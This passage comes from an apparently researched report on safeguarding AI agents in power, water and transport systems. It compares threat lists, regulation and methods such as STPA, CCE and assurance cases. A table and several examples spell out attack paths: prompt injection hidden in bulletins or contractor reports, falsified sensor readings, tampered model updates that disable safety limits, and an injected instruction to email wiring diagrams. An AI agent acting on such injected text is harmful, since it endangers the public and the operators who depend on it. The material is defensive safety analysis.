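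However, the ranking's inputs are flawed. Stewart and colleagues describe the OWASP list as one for language models, but its entries come from a separate OWASP list for machine learning in general. None of the ten entries covers hallucination or prompt injection, although they mention prompt injection among the risks behind their ranking. A utility could use the ranking to decide where an agent needs the most scrutiny, but would need another list to work out what to test.

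### NERC's standards and its survey

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the CIP standards, the mandatory security rules for the continent's high-voltage grid. According to a commentary on Energy Central, nearly all of them predate generative AI and neither endorse nor prohibit it. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reviews the standards against newer risks. NERC's staff began with 34 risks, surveyed the industry about them in July 2025, and scored 22 for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protection.

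In the survey, supply chain ranked first, phishing and social engineering fourth, and attacks on AI tools 18th of the 21 risks shown in *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation (Buchanan, 2026).

This low position is weak evidence about agents. There were only 88 responses, and few utilities could have had an agent worth attacking at the time. The question also covered only attacks on AI tools, not an agent's own errors. NERC's later scoring has a similar bias, because it counts historical precedent towards likelihood and a new technology has little history. But the respondents may well have been right about their own priorities, especially if they had no agent yet.

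Buchanan also reports that 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. Giving engineers several AI taxonomies at once could cause similar fatigue.

NERC then matched the risks to protective measures, looking for measures that each reduced many risks. It recommended wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), better basic security, and protection for data sent over public telecommunications networks. Several of the recommendations in Buchanan's presentation would help against AI threats, although none is specific to AI. For example, multi-factor authentication makes it harder for an intruder to reach an agent's settings.

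Coverage is a bigger problem. According to NERC, most operational technology on the high-voltage grid now falls outside the stricter rules, which apply only to systems rated as medium or high impact. Even where the rules apply, they can miss changes in AI. One standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to record how a protected system is configured. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that record.

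### Water

People usually have more time to respond in water systems. Suppose the six-metre tank from the earlier examples has an area of 300 square metres, and 100 cubic metres more flow in each hour than customers draw out. The level rises by a third of a metre an hour (100 ÷ 300). If an agent ignores the five-metre stop level, the operator has three hours after the water reaches that level before the tank overflows.

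Pipes can fail much faster. When a valve suddenly stops moving water, the pressure rises by

density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed.

If water has a density of about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure wave travels at 1,000 metres per second and the flow slows by 1 metre per second, the pressure rises by a million pascals, or 10 bar, which can burst a weak main. The full rise occurs only if the valve closes before the wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes about four seconds in a main two kilometres long. Gearing that makes the valve close slowly therefore removes most of the danger.

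Mistakes in water treatment take longer to show, and they are harder to undo once people have drunk the water. Under US rules for plants that treat surface water, the disinfectant level in water entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Plants serving more than 3,300 people must measure it continuously. Smaller plants may take samples by hand, and the smallest need only one a day. If an agent hallucinated a chlorine dose, a city plant could therefore detect the error within minutes, but a village plant might not notice until the next morning.

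Stopping a pump is a good fallback while the tanks hold water. If the pump stays off too long, pressure falls and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes. Stopping the chlorine feed while water keeps flowing is dangerous from the start. Many small systems are simple enough for one person to run by hand, but that person must be on duty when the agent fails.

Water companies mostly use machine learning to find leaks, choose which mains to replace and schedule pumps. Few public documents describe agents that control water treatment.

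The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees drinking water in the United States. Under a 2018 law, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their computers and automated systems and review the assessment every five years. The law does not mention AI, but an agent connected to the pumps clearly belongs in that assessment. Roughly four in five of the country's 50,000 or so community water systems are too small to be covered. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the routine inspections that states carry out, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

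The water sector seems to have no AI threat taxonomy of its own and relies on general ones. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, sent its members a summary of the CISA guidance the day after its release. The summary, *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), repeats the four general principles and urges utilities not to introduce extra operational risk. It adds no threats specific to water, so a small utility must work out for itself what "data quality" means for a chlorine sensor.

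Stewart and colleagues found that small electricity companies often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed, and the same is probably true of small water utilities. Physical limits may suit small utilities better than safeguards that depend on the vendor or on AI expertise. For example, a dosing pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine protects the town from an overdose whatever the software does.

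### Transport

In aviation, the fallback is to carry on with simpler equipment, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each would close a gap of five nautical miles, a common minimum separation, in 20 seconds. Controllers can manage without advisory software if they handle fewer aircraft, and pilots can fly without an autopilot.

Aviation regulators already link the evidence they demand to the severity of a failure. On a large airliner, a failure that could cause a crash must be extremely improbable, which conventionally means less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers of the most critical software must also trace each requirement through to the code and tests that satisfy it. Such tracing works badly for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular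 requirement.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn afterwards. A regulator can test and approve a fixed version, but the approval no longer holds once the model changes. This distinction would also help a power company whose vendor updates a model every few weeks.

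The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning systems by how much they take over from people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and level 3 systems act much more independently. EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. EASA expects developers to define in advance the conditions in which a model will operate. This is feasible for a model that recognises runways in camera images, but much harder for an agent that can read any document and choose its own steps.

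A train can stop, but at 160 kilometres per hour, braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs about 63 seconds and 1.4 kilometres to do so. Railways therefore rely on equipment that prevents unsafe movements in advance. An interlocking is the logic that stops a signaller from setting two conflicting routes or moving a switch under a train. It is an old example of what engineers might now call a consequence gate, a check outside the agent that predicts the physical effect of a proposed action and blocks the action if that effect is unsafe. If a dispatching agent proposes a conflicting route, the interlocking blocks it, which causes a delay.

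European railway standards assign safety functions an integrity level from 1 to 4, with higher levels requiring stricter evidence, and EU law requires an independent assessment of changes that significantly affect safety. The 2011 edition of the main railway software standard, since replaced, advised against AI-based fault correction at all four levels. US law requires many main lines to have positive train control, which brakes trains automatically to prevent collisions, excessive speed and entry into protected work zones. Railways have mostly used AI outside these functions, for work such as inspecting track images and planning maintenance.

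Road traffic has the crudest fallback and the loosest regulation. A typical US signal cabinet contains a monitor, separate from the controller that times the lights. If the monitor detects green on two conflicting approaches, it switches the junction to flashing lights in about half a second, and drivers take turns. Police officers can also direct traffic by hand. Technical standards cover the cabinet, but no regulator certifies a city's traffic management centre the way the FAA certifies an aircraft. Google's Green Light project already uses AI to suggest new signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject.

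None of these three modes appears to have a published threat taxonomy for AI agents. Their certification regimes are based on how bad a failure would be and how strong the evidence is, which is useful for ranking safeguards. Transport engineers still need the general lists from OWASP, MITRE and the government agencies to identify how an agent might fail or be attacked.

### Twelve paths from threat to harm

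The table gives one illustrative path for each of the four threats in each sector. None of the twelve paths describes an actual incident. The grid-splitting case adapts an example from Stewart and colleagues, and the forecasting case builds on the gap that Ampyx Cyber describes. The times are rough and apply only if the agent can act or a person follows its advice without checking.

| Threat | Sector | Entry point | Unsafe action | Time to intervene | Existing barrier |
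|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Power | Hidden text in an equipment bulletin | Alarm tool omits temperature warnings, and operators keep overloading a transformer | Tens of minutes or more | Transformer's own temperature relay |
| Prompt injection | Water | Hidden text in a contractor's report | Agent raises a tank's stop level to eight metres | About three hours | Float switch |
| Prompt injection | Transport (road) | Hidden text in a public report of a blocked road | Agent shortens the time pedestrians have to cross | A minute or two, until the next signal cycle | Minimum times stored in the roadside controller |
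| Hallucination | Power | Agent's false report that a crew has left | Operator closes the breaker | None once the breaker closes | Workers' padlock, earthing of the line |
| Hallucination | Water | Agent's wrong answer about a chlorine dose | Operator sets the feed too low | Minutes to a day, depending on monitoring | Chlorine analyser or hand sample |
| Hallucination | Transport (rail) | Agent's false report that track workers have left | Dispatcher lets a train in | About a minute, if the driver sees the workers far enough ahead | Rule that the workers' leader must release the track |
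| Manipulation | Power | Falsified frequency readings | Automatic controller splits the grid | Seconds or less | Comparison with independent measurements |
| Manipulation | Water | Falsified flow readings that suggest a burst main | Agent slams a valve shut | Seconds | Slow-closing gear, pressure relief valve |
| Manipulation | Transport (air) | Falsified aircraft positions | Advisory tool suggests a turn towards another aircraft | About 20 seconds if they are head-on and five miles apart | Separate radar data, collision warning on board |
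| Supply-chain attack | Power | Tampered update to a forecasting model | Operator schedules too few generators | Hours | Second forecast, reserve generators |
| Supply-chain attack | Water | Tampered update to the tool that reads pump status | Agent shows a stopped chlorine pump as running | Minutes to a day, depending on monitoring | Chlorine analyser or hand sample |
| Supply-chain attack | Transport (rail) | Tampered update to a model that inspects track images | Inspectors miss a growing crack | Days to weeks | Separate ultrasonic inspection |

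The time available to respond varies almost as much within a sector as between sectors. A water operator might have three hours to deal with the overfilled tank but only seconds for the valve. Ranking threats by sector alone ("power is fast, water is slow") would therefore mislead, as would ranking them by name. Human approval could work for the tank and the generator schedule because someone has time to think. It would help with the valve only if the agent had to wait for approval before acting.

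The two hallucinations about absent workers look identical, but different barriers protect the workers. The padlock works whatever anyone in the control room believes. Positive train control protects a work zone only while the zone exists in the system. If a dispatcher trusted the agent and found a way to remove the zone without the release from the workers' leader, the automatic braking would no longer protect the workers. An assurance engineer should check whether each barrier depends on the information the agent got wrong.

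Physics makes some false data easy to spot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, explain that attacks on grid models differ from attacks on image recognition because false measurements have to fit physical laws and the structure of the grid, as well as get past existing detectors. For example, the current flowing into any junction in a grid must equal the current flowing out. An intruder who alters one reading breaks that balance and must alter several others consistently to hide the change. This makes the knowledge that Ruan and colleagues worry about valuable to an attacker.

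A water tank allows a similar check. If inflow exceeds outflow by 100 cubic metres an hour, the level in the example tank must rise by a third of a metre each hour, so a constant reading is suspicious. But a small utility may have one level sensor and no reliable flow meter to check it against. A second instrument might then be more useful than software that looks for unusual patterns in the first one's readings. In the valve example, a pressure gauge could serve the same purpose, since a burst main normally makes pressure drop.

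Supply-chain attacks generally leave more time in these examples, but they can affect many sites at once. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks of AI. If a hundred batteries on one grid receive the same faulty update and discharge together, their errors add up, and the grid could fail even though each battery alone would be harmless. The same faulty update at a hundred water utilities would cause separate local problems, because an overflowing tank in one town would not affect the tank in the next. This could still be very serious, particularly if the utilities all needed help from the same vendor. Staggered updates are useful in both sectors and especially valuable in power.

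### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

Unlike the threat lists, the EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by use, and it puts the strictest duties short of a ban on uses it calls high-risk. In infrastructure, it lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, so a forecasting tool is not high-risk merely because a power company uses it.

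It is hard to determine what counts as a safety component. The Act as adopted defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The explanatory text at the start of the Act is narrower. It describes systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as those that monitor water pressure, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

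An agent that adjusts pumps to save electricity seems to fall outside the category because its purpose is not safety. But if its failure could burst a main, it seems to meet the second half of the definition. A utility in this position should probably get legal advice, and it should analyse the hazard whatever the answer, because the legal classification does not change the physical risk.

Rail and aviation already have their own EU safety laws. An AI safety component in either sector can count as high-risk under the Act if those laws require an outside body to assess the product, but most of the Act's duties still do not apply directly. Instead, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rail and aviation rules. An AI safety component in railway signalling is therefore governed mainly by railway law, whereas one that controls traffic lights comes directly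 under the Act.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, including the infrastructure uses above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

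When the duties begin, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout each system's life, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. A utility can also become a provider, with the same duties, if it takes a general-purpose agent bought for office work and gives it a safety function at a pumping station.

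The Act's cybersecurity requirements list data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't listed but would fit under inputs designed to make a model err. The closest match for hallucination is the Act's separate requirement for accuracy.

For an engineer prioritizing safeguards, the Act's rules on risk management are more useful than that list. They call first for removing or reducing a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then for controlling what remains, and then for informing and training users. At the pumping station, the engineer would first deny the agent any command that could slam the valve shut, then filter its incoming email, and only then rely on a warning in the operator's manual.

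## Methods that turn a list of threats into a ranking of safeguards

The AI Act puts design changes first and training last, but that order doesn't help an engineer choose between two design changes when there is money for only one. A list of threats doesn't help either, because it only describes what can go wrong. To rank safeguards, engineers can score each threat by likelihood and severity, work back from the losses they most want to avoid to their causes, or write out the argument that the system is safe and look for its weak points.

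The evidence for these methods is mostly argument, along with worked cases from their developers. Argument can show that a method will always miss a certain kind of problem, but only studies of people and plants could show how often that problem occurs, or whether engineers who use the method end up with safer plants.

This section uses the same example for every method. An AI agent at a waterworks reads a chlorine analyser, a flow meter, laboratory records and emailed reports about the river. It then sends a target chlorine dose to the dosing controller. Too little chlorine leaves germs in the water, and far too much can make people ill.

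### Scoring threats by likelihood and severity

To score threats, a team describes what each one on the list could lead to at the plant, estimates how often that would happen and how bad it would be, and multiplies the two. If prompt injection would cause a wrong chemical dose once in ten years, and each case would cost $1 million in bottled water, flushing and medical bills, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The team then ranks the threats by expected loss and looks for safeguards against those at the top.

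Teams without such figures can rate severity and likelihood in words, then look up the risk level in a grid called a risk matrix. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) reproduces the matrix from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard. It has four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and likelihoods from improbable to frequent. An improbable catastrophe and a frequent negligible event are both rated "medium" risk, so the poisoning of a town could rank the same as a daily nuisance alarm.

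Replacing the words with numbers from 1 upwards doesn't fix this. Suppose each step up either scale is a tenfold increase. A threat with severity 4 and likelihood 1 then has ten times the expected harm of one with severity 2 and likelihood 2, but both score 4 when severity is multiplied by likelihood.

A ranking of threats is not yet a ranking of safeguards. To give full credit to a safeguard that works against several threats, like the padlock on the breaker, engineers can calculate

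harm prevented per year = the total, over all threats, of (cases per year × harm per case × share of cases the safeguard stops).

They can then compare this with the cost.

Likelihood is the weakest part of the method, according to Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA. She argues that nobody can predict it accurately for a new system, because the records describe older designs used in other ways. The official assessors of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because of duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson replies that duplicates only protect against parts that wear out, and software doesn't wear out. An STPA analysis of the same helicopter found realistic ways for all the supposedly improbable failures to happen. In her second case, a new naval vessel went into service based on its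 official assessment, although an STPA analysis had found further problems. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine, in what sounded to Leveson like one of the STPA scenarios.

Leveson, who developed the rival method, chose these two cases, and she calls such evidence anecdotal. The cases don't show how many of the other STPA scenarios never happened. Her point about duplicates applies to AI agents regardless, because two agents that check each other's work may well make the same mistake if both run on the same model.

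She also cites earlier research showing that risk matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe. A utility's AI threats may follow this pattern, since hallucinations are probably common and mostly harmless, while a compromised supplier is rare and could affect many sites at once.

There is still a good case for starting from threats. Scoring is quick, and a list contains knowledge that a water engineer may lack, such as that hidden text in a report can redirect an agent. A list could also correct a bias Leveson describes, in which people tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't easily think of a way for it to happen. A good description of an attack gives them one. But the list could also overcorrect, since people overrate dramatic events. They may overrate the risk of an intruder poisoning a town relative to that of a misread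 laboratory record.

Assessors may also reach different answers, and UK government guidance on cyber security risk assessments warns that the people involved may interpret the results differently. It recommends using good data and a structured model, and deciding clearly who has the final say. These steps would make the scores more consistent, but a team can still agree on the wrong likelihood.

### Starting from losses with STPA

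STPA begins at the other end. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps.

First, stakeholders agree on the losses they want to prevent. At the waterworks, these might be illness, an interrupted supply and the theft of sensitive data. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses in worst-case conditions, such as "water leaves the works with too little chlorine". Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, without mentioning components or causes. The analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that would prevent it, such as "water leaving the works must contain enough chlorine".

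The second step is to draw a diagram showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The operator commands the agent, the agent commands the dosing controller, and the controller commands the pump, while readings from the chlorine analyser travel back up. Many accidents start when the information a controller relies on no longer matches the state of the plant.

In the third step, analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four standard possibilities.

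| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The agent sets the dose ten times too high |
| The controller fails to give a command that is needed | The agent leaves the dose unchanged after a storm muddies the river |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent raises the dose an hour after the muddy water has passed through |
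| The command stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps a temporary high dose going after the river clears |

Analysts look for causes only in the fourth step. A faulty analyser or a hallucinated laboratory result could explain the unchanged dose. The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the first three steps and adds deliberate causes to the fourth, such as falsified readings or an instruction hidden in a river report.

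A threat list fits naturally into the fourth step, because it can remind analysts of causes they have forgotten. The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends both threat lists and hazard analysis methods but doesn't explain how to combine them. It lists OWASP and ATLAS under deployment, and STPA and STPA-Sec in a closing part on future risks.

Starting from losses suits a plant that will run for decades, because losses and hazards change slowly. When OWASP reordered its language-model list in August 2026, a waterworks that had used STPA would have had no reason to revisit the first three steps of its analysis. A safeguard that enforces a constraint also works against causes that nobody has thought of yet.

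However, STPA doesn't produce a full ranking of safeguards by itself. Leveson and Thomas point out that every result traces back to one or more losses, so a team can rank the results by how much those losses matter. But at a waterworks, many results would trace back to illness and so would rank equally.

Leveson's 2019 article offers a way to break such ties, which is to keep severity but estimate likelihood from the strength of the safeguards available against each cause. The examples below are for the waterworks.

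1. Engineers can remove the cause through design, for example by fitting a dosing pump too small for an overdose.
2. Design can make the cause rarer or keep it in check, as a dose limit outside the agent would.
3. Equipment or staff can detect the problem and reduce the harm, as with an alarm on the chlorine analyser.
4. Only training and procedures are available, such as an instruction to double-check the agent's dose.

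*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, uses the same idea to develop a replacement for the military matrix. It uses the effectiveness of mitigation as a proxy for probability.

Rating likelihood by the available safeguards bases the ranking on something engineers know about. But a cause that they can address only through training gets a high likelihood even if it almost never occurs. The four levels also leave out cost, and Leveson concedes that they may be too simple. In a NASA study of possible spacecraft designs, she and her colleagues asked experts to rate each mitigation's cost, difficulty and effectiveness, then combined the ratings in a weighted average, which still required someone to choose the weights.

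For another NASA project, on new software tools for air traffic controllers, they replaced likelihood with a set of questions. Could the tools reduce the controllers' awareness of the traffic, or the skills they would need as a backup? Could a new feature make an existing safety measure ineffective? An engineer could ask the same questions about an AI agent without estimating how often anyone will attack it.

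### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Leveson and Thomas, two of STPA's main advocates, report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods did, plus many more, and took less time and money. This is a strong claim, and their handbook gives few details of the comparisons. The older methods it names include fault trees, which trace how component failures combine, but no AI threat lists, so the comparisons don't show that STPA would find more problems with an agent than OWASP's list would. Finding more scenarios may also make it harder to choose between safeguards, because there is more to rank.

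*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to software trained by trial and error, explains that the method's steps fit traditional engineered components well but need reinterpretation when the controller is a neural network. An agent that picks its own tools poses a similar problem, because analysts can't list in advance everything it might try. They can, however, list every command the dosing controller will accept, and that list is usually much shorter. This is another reason to study the connection between the agent and the plant before studying the agent.

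STPA is also laborious, and engineers have started to use language models to help with it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and identifies hazards in the analysis process, such as unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the results. A water company that used an AI tool to save time could therefore expose its own hazard analysis to prompt injection.

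### Consequence-driven engineering

Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) is a four-phase method for protecting infrastructure from sabotage. Idaho National Laboratory developed it and also published Stewart and colleagues' ranking of grid uses.

First, managers and engineers list the events that would most damage the organisation's ability to do its job. They score these by severity, using criteria such as the area affected, the duration and the danger to the public. They assume a skilled attacker who already has access, so likelihood barely affects the score. Second, they trace everything each event would depend on, including equipment, software, suppliers and documents. Third, they plan the attack as an adversary would, working out what knowledge and access it would require. Fourth, they change the engineering so that the attack can't cause the event. Where that is impossible,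 they look for places to detect and interrupt the attack.

At the waterworks, the worst event might be too much chlorine in the whole town's water. In the second phase, analysts might find that one vendor has remote access to both the agent and the device that limits its doses. A good fix might be a small day tank between the main chlorine store and the pump, which has nothing to do with AI but would cap the amount of chlorine that any fault or attack could release.

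CCE keeps a rare but disastrous attack on the list even if someone guessed that its probability was low. It also keeps the work manageable, since a team studies only a handful of events in depth. The main objection is that the method was designed for sabotage. A hallucination involves no adversary, so a team that followed CCE strictly would have no reason to consider it, although many of the resulting safeguards would help against it anyway. A small utility could also spend its whole budget on preventing the mass poisoning while minor dosing errors happened every month.

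Like a threat list, CCE is incomplete, because an event that nobody thinks of gets no protection. The team still needs to know a great deal about threats in the third phase, where a catalogue such as ATLAS would be useful.

### Assurance cases and their objections

An engineer can also build an assurance case, which starts from the claim that the system is safe, and use the threat list to challenge that claim. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim for the waterworks might be that the agent can't cause unsafe water to leave the works. One supporting claim would be that a separate device blocks any dose outside a set range, and the evidence would include test records and wiring diagrams.

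Specialists use the term "defeater" for a possible weakness in such an argument. Each entry on a threat list can suggest one.

| Threat | Possible objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A dose inside the permitted range could still be too low for muddy water | Test showing that the chlorine analyser stops the flow in time |
| Prompt injection | A hijacked agent could change the range | Proof that only a key switch on site can change it |
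| Manipulation | The agent and the limit read the same flow meter | Wiring diagram showing separate meters |
| Supply-chain attack | One vendor's update could alter both the agent and the limit | Separate suppliers, or a test of the limit after every update |

This method needs no probabilities. An unanswered objection points to the next test or safeguard, and the structure of the argument gives a rough order of priority. If the replies to all four threats depend on the claim that the limit is independent, a doubt about that claim should take priority over a doubt about the text filter.

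The quality of the objections depends on the list used to produce them. An engineer working from CISA's ten risks, for example, might never ask who updates the limit, so using two lists with different gaps would be safer than using one.

A well-organised assurance case can also look stronger than it is. Ikhwantri and colleagues built an AI tool that wrote 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. Of the tool's 356 items of evidence, 307 referred to a source document. They note that this measures whether evidence is traceable, not whether it is correct. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) warns that attackers can exploit the gap between a piece of evidence and the claim it is supposed to support. An assurance case could cite an agent's fluent explanation of why a dose is safe, even if that explanation has no reliable connection to how the agent chose the dose.

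Dykstra also argues that security teams tend to record whatever they don't understand as accepted risk. The remedy includes a register of the remaining unknowns and a record of assumptions, so that people can tell which assumptions no longer hold when something changes. For the waterworks, that record should include the assumption that the vendor can't access the limit remotely, and somebody should check it again after each maintenance contract.

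### Threats first or consequences first

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, make the strongest recent argument against organising the work around threats. In *SoK*, they review 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. They accept that attack labels are useful but argue that the labels don't explain how a local problem becomes a major failure.

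They imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant retrieves manuals, incident tickets and advice from vendors. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it, neighbouring systems come under strain, and other tools reuse the same bad information. Parts of this could count as prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, misuse or deception of the operator. The company could not work out from any of those names that it should limit the assistant's authority or rehearse a return to manual procedures.

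Thapa and colleagues conclude that assurance should focus more on the whole system and less on the model's robustness. One of their five criteria is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people need to check the alarm, decide what to do and confirm that their response worked. Suppose the chlorine analyser takes a sample every five minutes, the operator needs ten minutes to confirm an alarm, and stopping the pump takes another fifteen. Containment could then take half an hour, however quickly a detector inside the AI system flags the error. Spending money on a remote stop button might therefore be more worthwhile than buying a better detector.

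The review is persuasive about where to look, but it is a qualitative synthesis and has the least evidence on how failures spread between systems, which is the point most important to its argument. Thapa and colleagues found only 23 sources on this, compared with 157 on new AI capabilities for attack and defence, and they acknowledge that the evidence is sparse. Their framework also has five overlapping categories, and their grid example falls into all five. The framework would need a further method to rank the company's safeguards.

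People who prefer to start from threats reasonably argue that a consequence-first analysis shows where a barrier would do the most good, but engineers have to think about attackers to find out whether the barrier will survive. The protection the dose limit provides, for example, depends on who updates it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises in its risk management guidance that organisations need both a component-driven and a system-driven view of risk, but this leaves open which view should decide how money is spent.

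### The waterworks in figures

A calculation with invented figures shows what each side gets right. Suppose the agent would make 2.17 unsafe dose proposals a year with no safeguards: 2 from hallucination, 0.1 from prompt injection, 0.05 from manipulation and 0.02 from supply-chain attacks. Suppose also, for now, that all of these proposals are equally harmful.

The company can buy one of four safeguards. A text filter stops 60% of injections. Checking the agent's statements against the original records stops 70% of hallucinations. Component signing, which lets the company verify that software came from its supplier unaltered, stops 80% of supply-chain cases. An independent dose limit, a simple consequence gate, stops 95% of unsafe proposals whatever their cause. The table gives the number that would remain each year.

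| Threat | No safeguard | Text filter | Record checking | Component signing | Dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt injection | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Manipulation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Supply-chain attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | **2.17** | **2.11** | **0.77** | **2.15** | **0.11** |

The dose limit ranks first because it would leave about 0.11 unsafe proposals a year, while the other three safeguards combined would leave 0.69. An engineer who followed OWASP's language-model list and dealt with prompt injection first would buy the filter, which removes less than 3% of unsafe proposals.

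The limit ranks first partly because of the generous assumption that it stops 95% of unsafe proposals, which only experiments with real or simulated plants could support. It would still rank first if it stopped more than about 65% of them, because record checking removes 1.4 of the 2.17 cases.

This is ordinary threat scoring, and it reaches the answer that STPA or CCE would suggest. The arithmetic is neutral, so the result depends on whether the dose limit is among the options scored. A team that named one safeguard per threat could easily leave it out.

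Some people would give an attack more weight than a fault, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and try again. If each attack counts as much as *w* hallucinations, the filter's benefit is 0.06*w*, against 1.4 for record checking, so the filter ranks above record checking only when *w* is above about 23. The limit ranks above both at any weight, because it stops a larger share of each kind of attack and most of the hallucinations.

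Suppose that the limit and the agent share a vendor, and that a supply-chain compromise disables the limit. All 0.02 supply-chain cases a year then get through. The total remaining rises only from about 0.11 to 0.13 a year, but the supply-chain share rises from 1% to 16%.

The limit is still the best first purchase, but the choice of second purchase is closer. Once the limit is in place, record checking would remove another 0.07 cases a year and signing 0.016. Signing would overtake record checking if attacks counted more than about four times as much as faults. With a truly independent limit, attacks would have to count about 88 times as much. Buying the limit from a different supplier might be better still, since it would remove 0.019 cases a year and might cost very little. A consequence-first analysis that treated the limit as a solid barrier would not show these differences.

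The 80% for signing may also be too high. Thapa and colleagues point out that signatures and similar checks show where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it, but don't prove that it behaves safely. A harmful update shipped by the supplier itself would have a valid signature.

The model counts only unsafe doses, so it omits an injected instruction that makes the agent email the plant's wiring diagrams to a stranger. The dose limit wouldn't prevent that leak, but the filter might. STPA would cover the leak if someone had listed stolen data as a loss at the start.

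It also ignores slow harm from doses within the permitted range. An agent could keep the chlorine slightly too low for weeks, or slightly too high, which can produce harmful by-products as chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water. An attacker who knew the range would stay inside it, so the 95% might hold for hallucinations but be far too high for a careful intruder. A fixed range also does not help when the agent leaves yesterday's dose in place after a storm, the second kind of unsafe command in the STPA table. The works would still need an analyser that measures the chlorine in the treated water.

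The model assumes that the safeguards fail independently, except through their shared vendor. But a language model checking the records might misread the same ambiguous laboratory report as the agent. A disabled limit would also let hallucinations through until somebody noticed. If each compromise went unnoticed for six months, that would add roughly another 0.02 unsafe doses a year, doubling the effect of the supply-chain attack.

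A real waterworks could replace some of the invented figures with its own. If the agent only advised for a year while operators checked every proposal, the company would learn roughly whether hallucinations caused 2 unsafe proposals a year or 20. It could not check the supply-chain figure this way, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02 a year would take about 150 years without a case, or three years without one at fifty plants, if the plants were alike and shared no suppliers.

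## What audits and surveys show about use

The waterworks calculation depended on how often each threat would lead to harm and which safeguards would stop it, and no threat list supplies either. In early 2024, nine US federal agencies used a set of threat categories to assess the risks of AI in infrastructure, but none of their assessments included both. Surveys since then give some idea of how much operators use AI and what their staff do with it, although companies that sell security products paid for most of the large ones.

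### The GAO audit

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI risk covering the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. President Biden had ordered the assessments in October 2023 and given the agencies 90 days. The Department of Energy, the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency took part. GAO did not name the sectors in its findings because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so outsiders can't compare power, water and transport.

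In late 2023, CISA gave the agencies a template for their assessments that included the three threat categories DHS published in April 2024. GAO then checked each finished assessment for six activities it had drawn from federal guidance.

| Activity | Complete | Incomplete or missing | In the 2023 template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 partly complete | Yes |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None | Yes |
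| Identify potential risks (threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact) | 0 | 16 partly complete, 1 missing | Yes, but without likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk (likelihood and impact together) | 0 | 17 | No |
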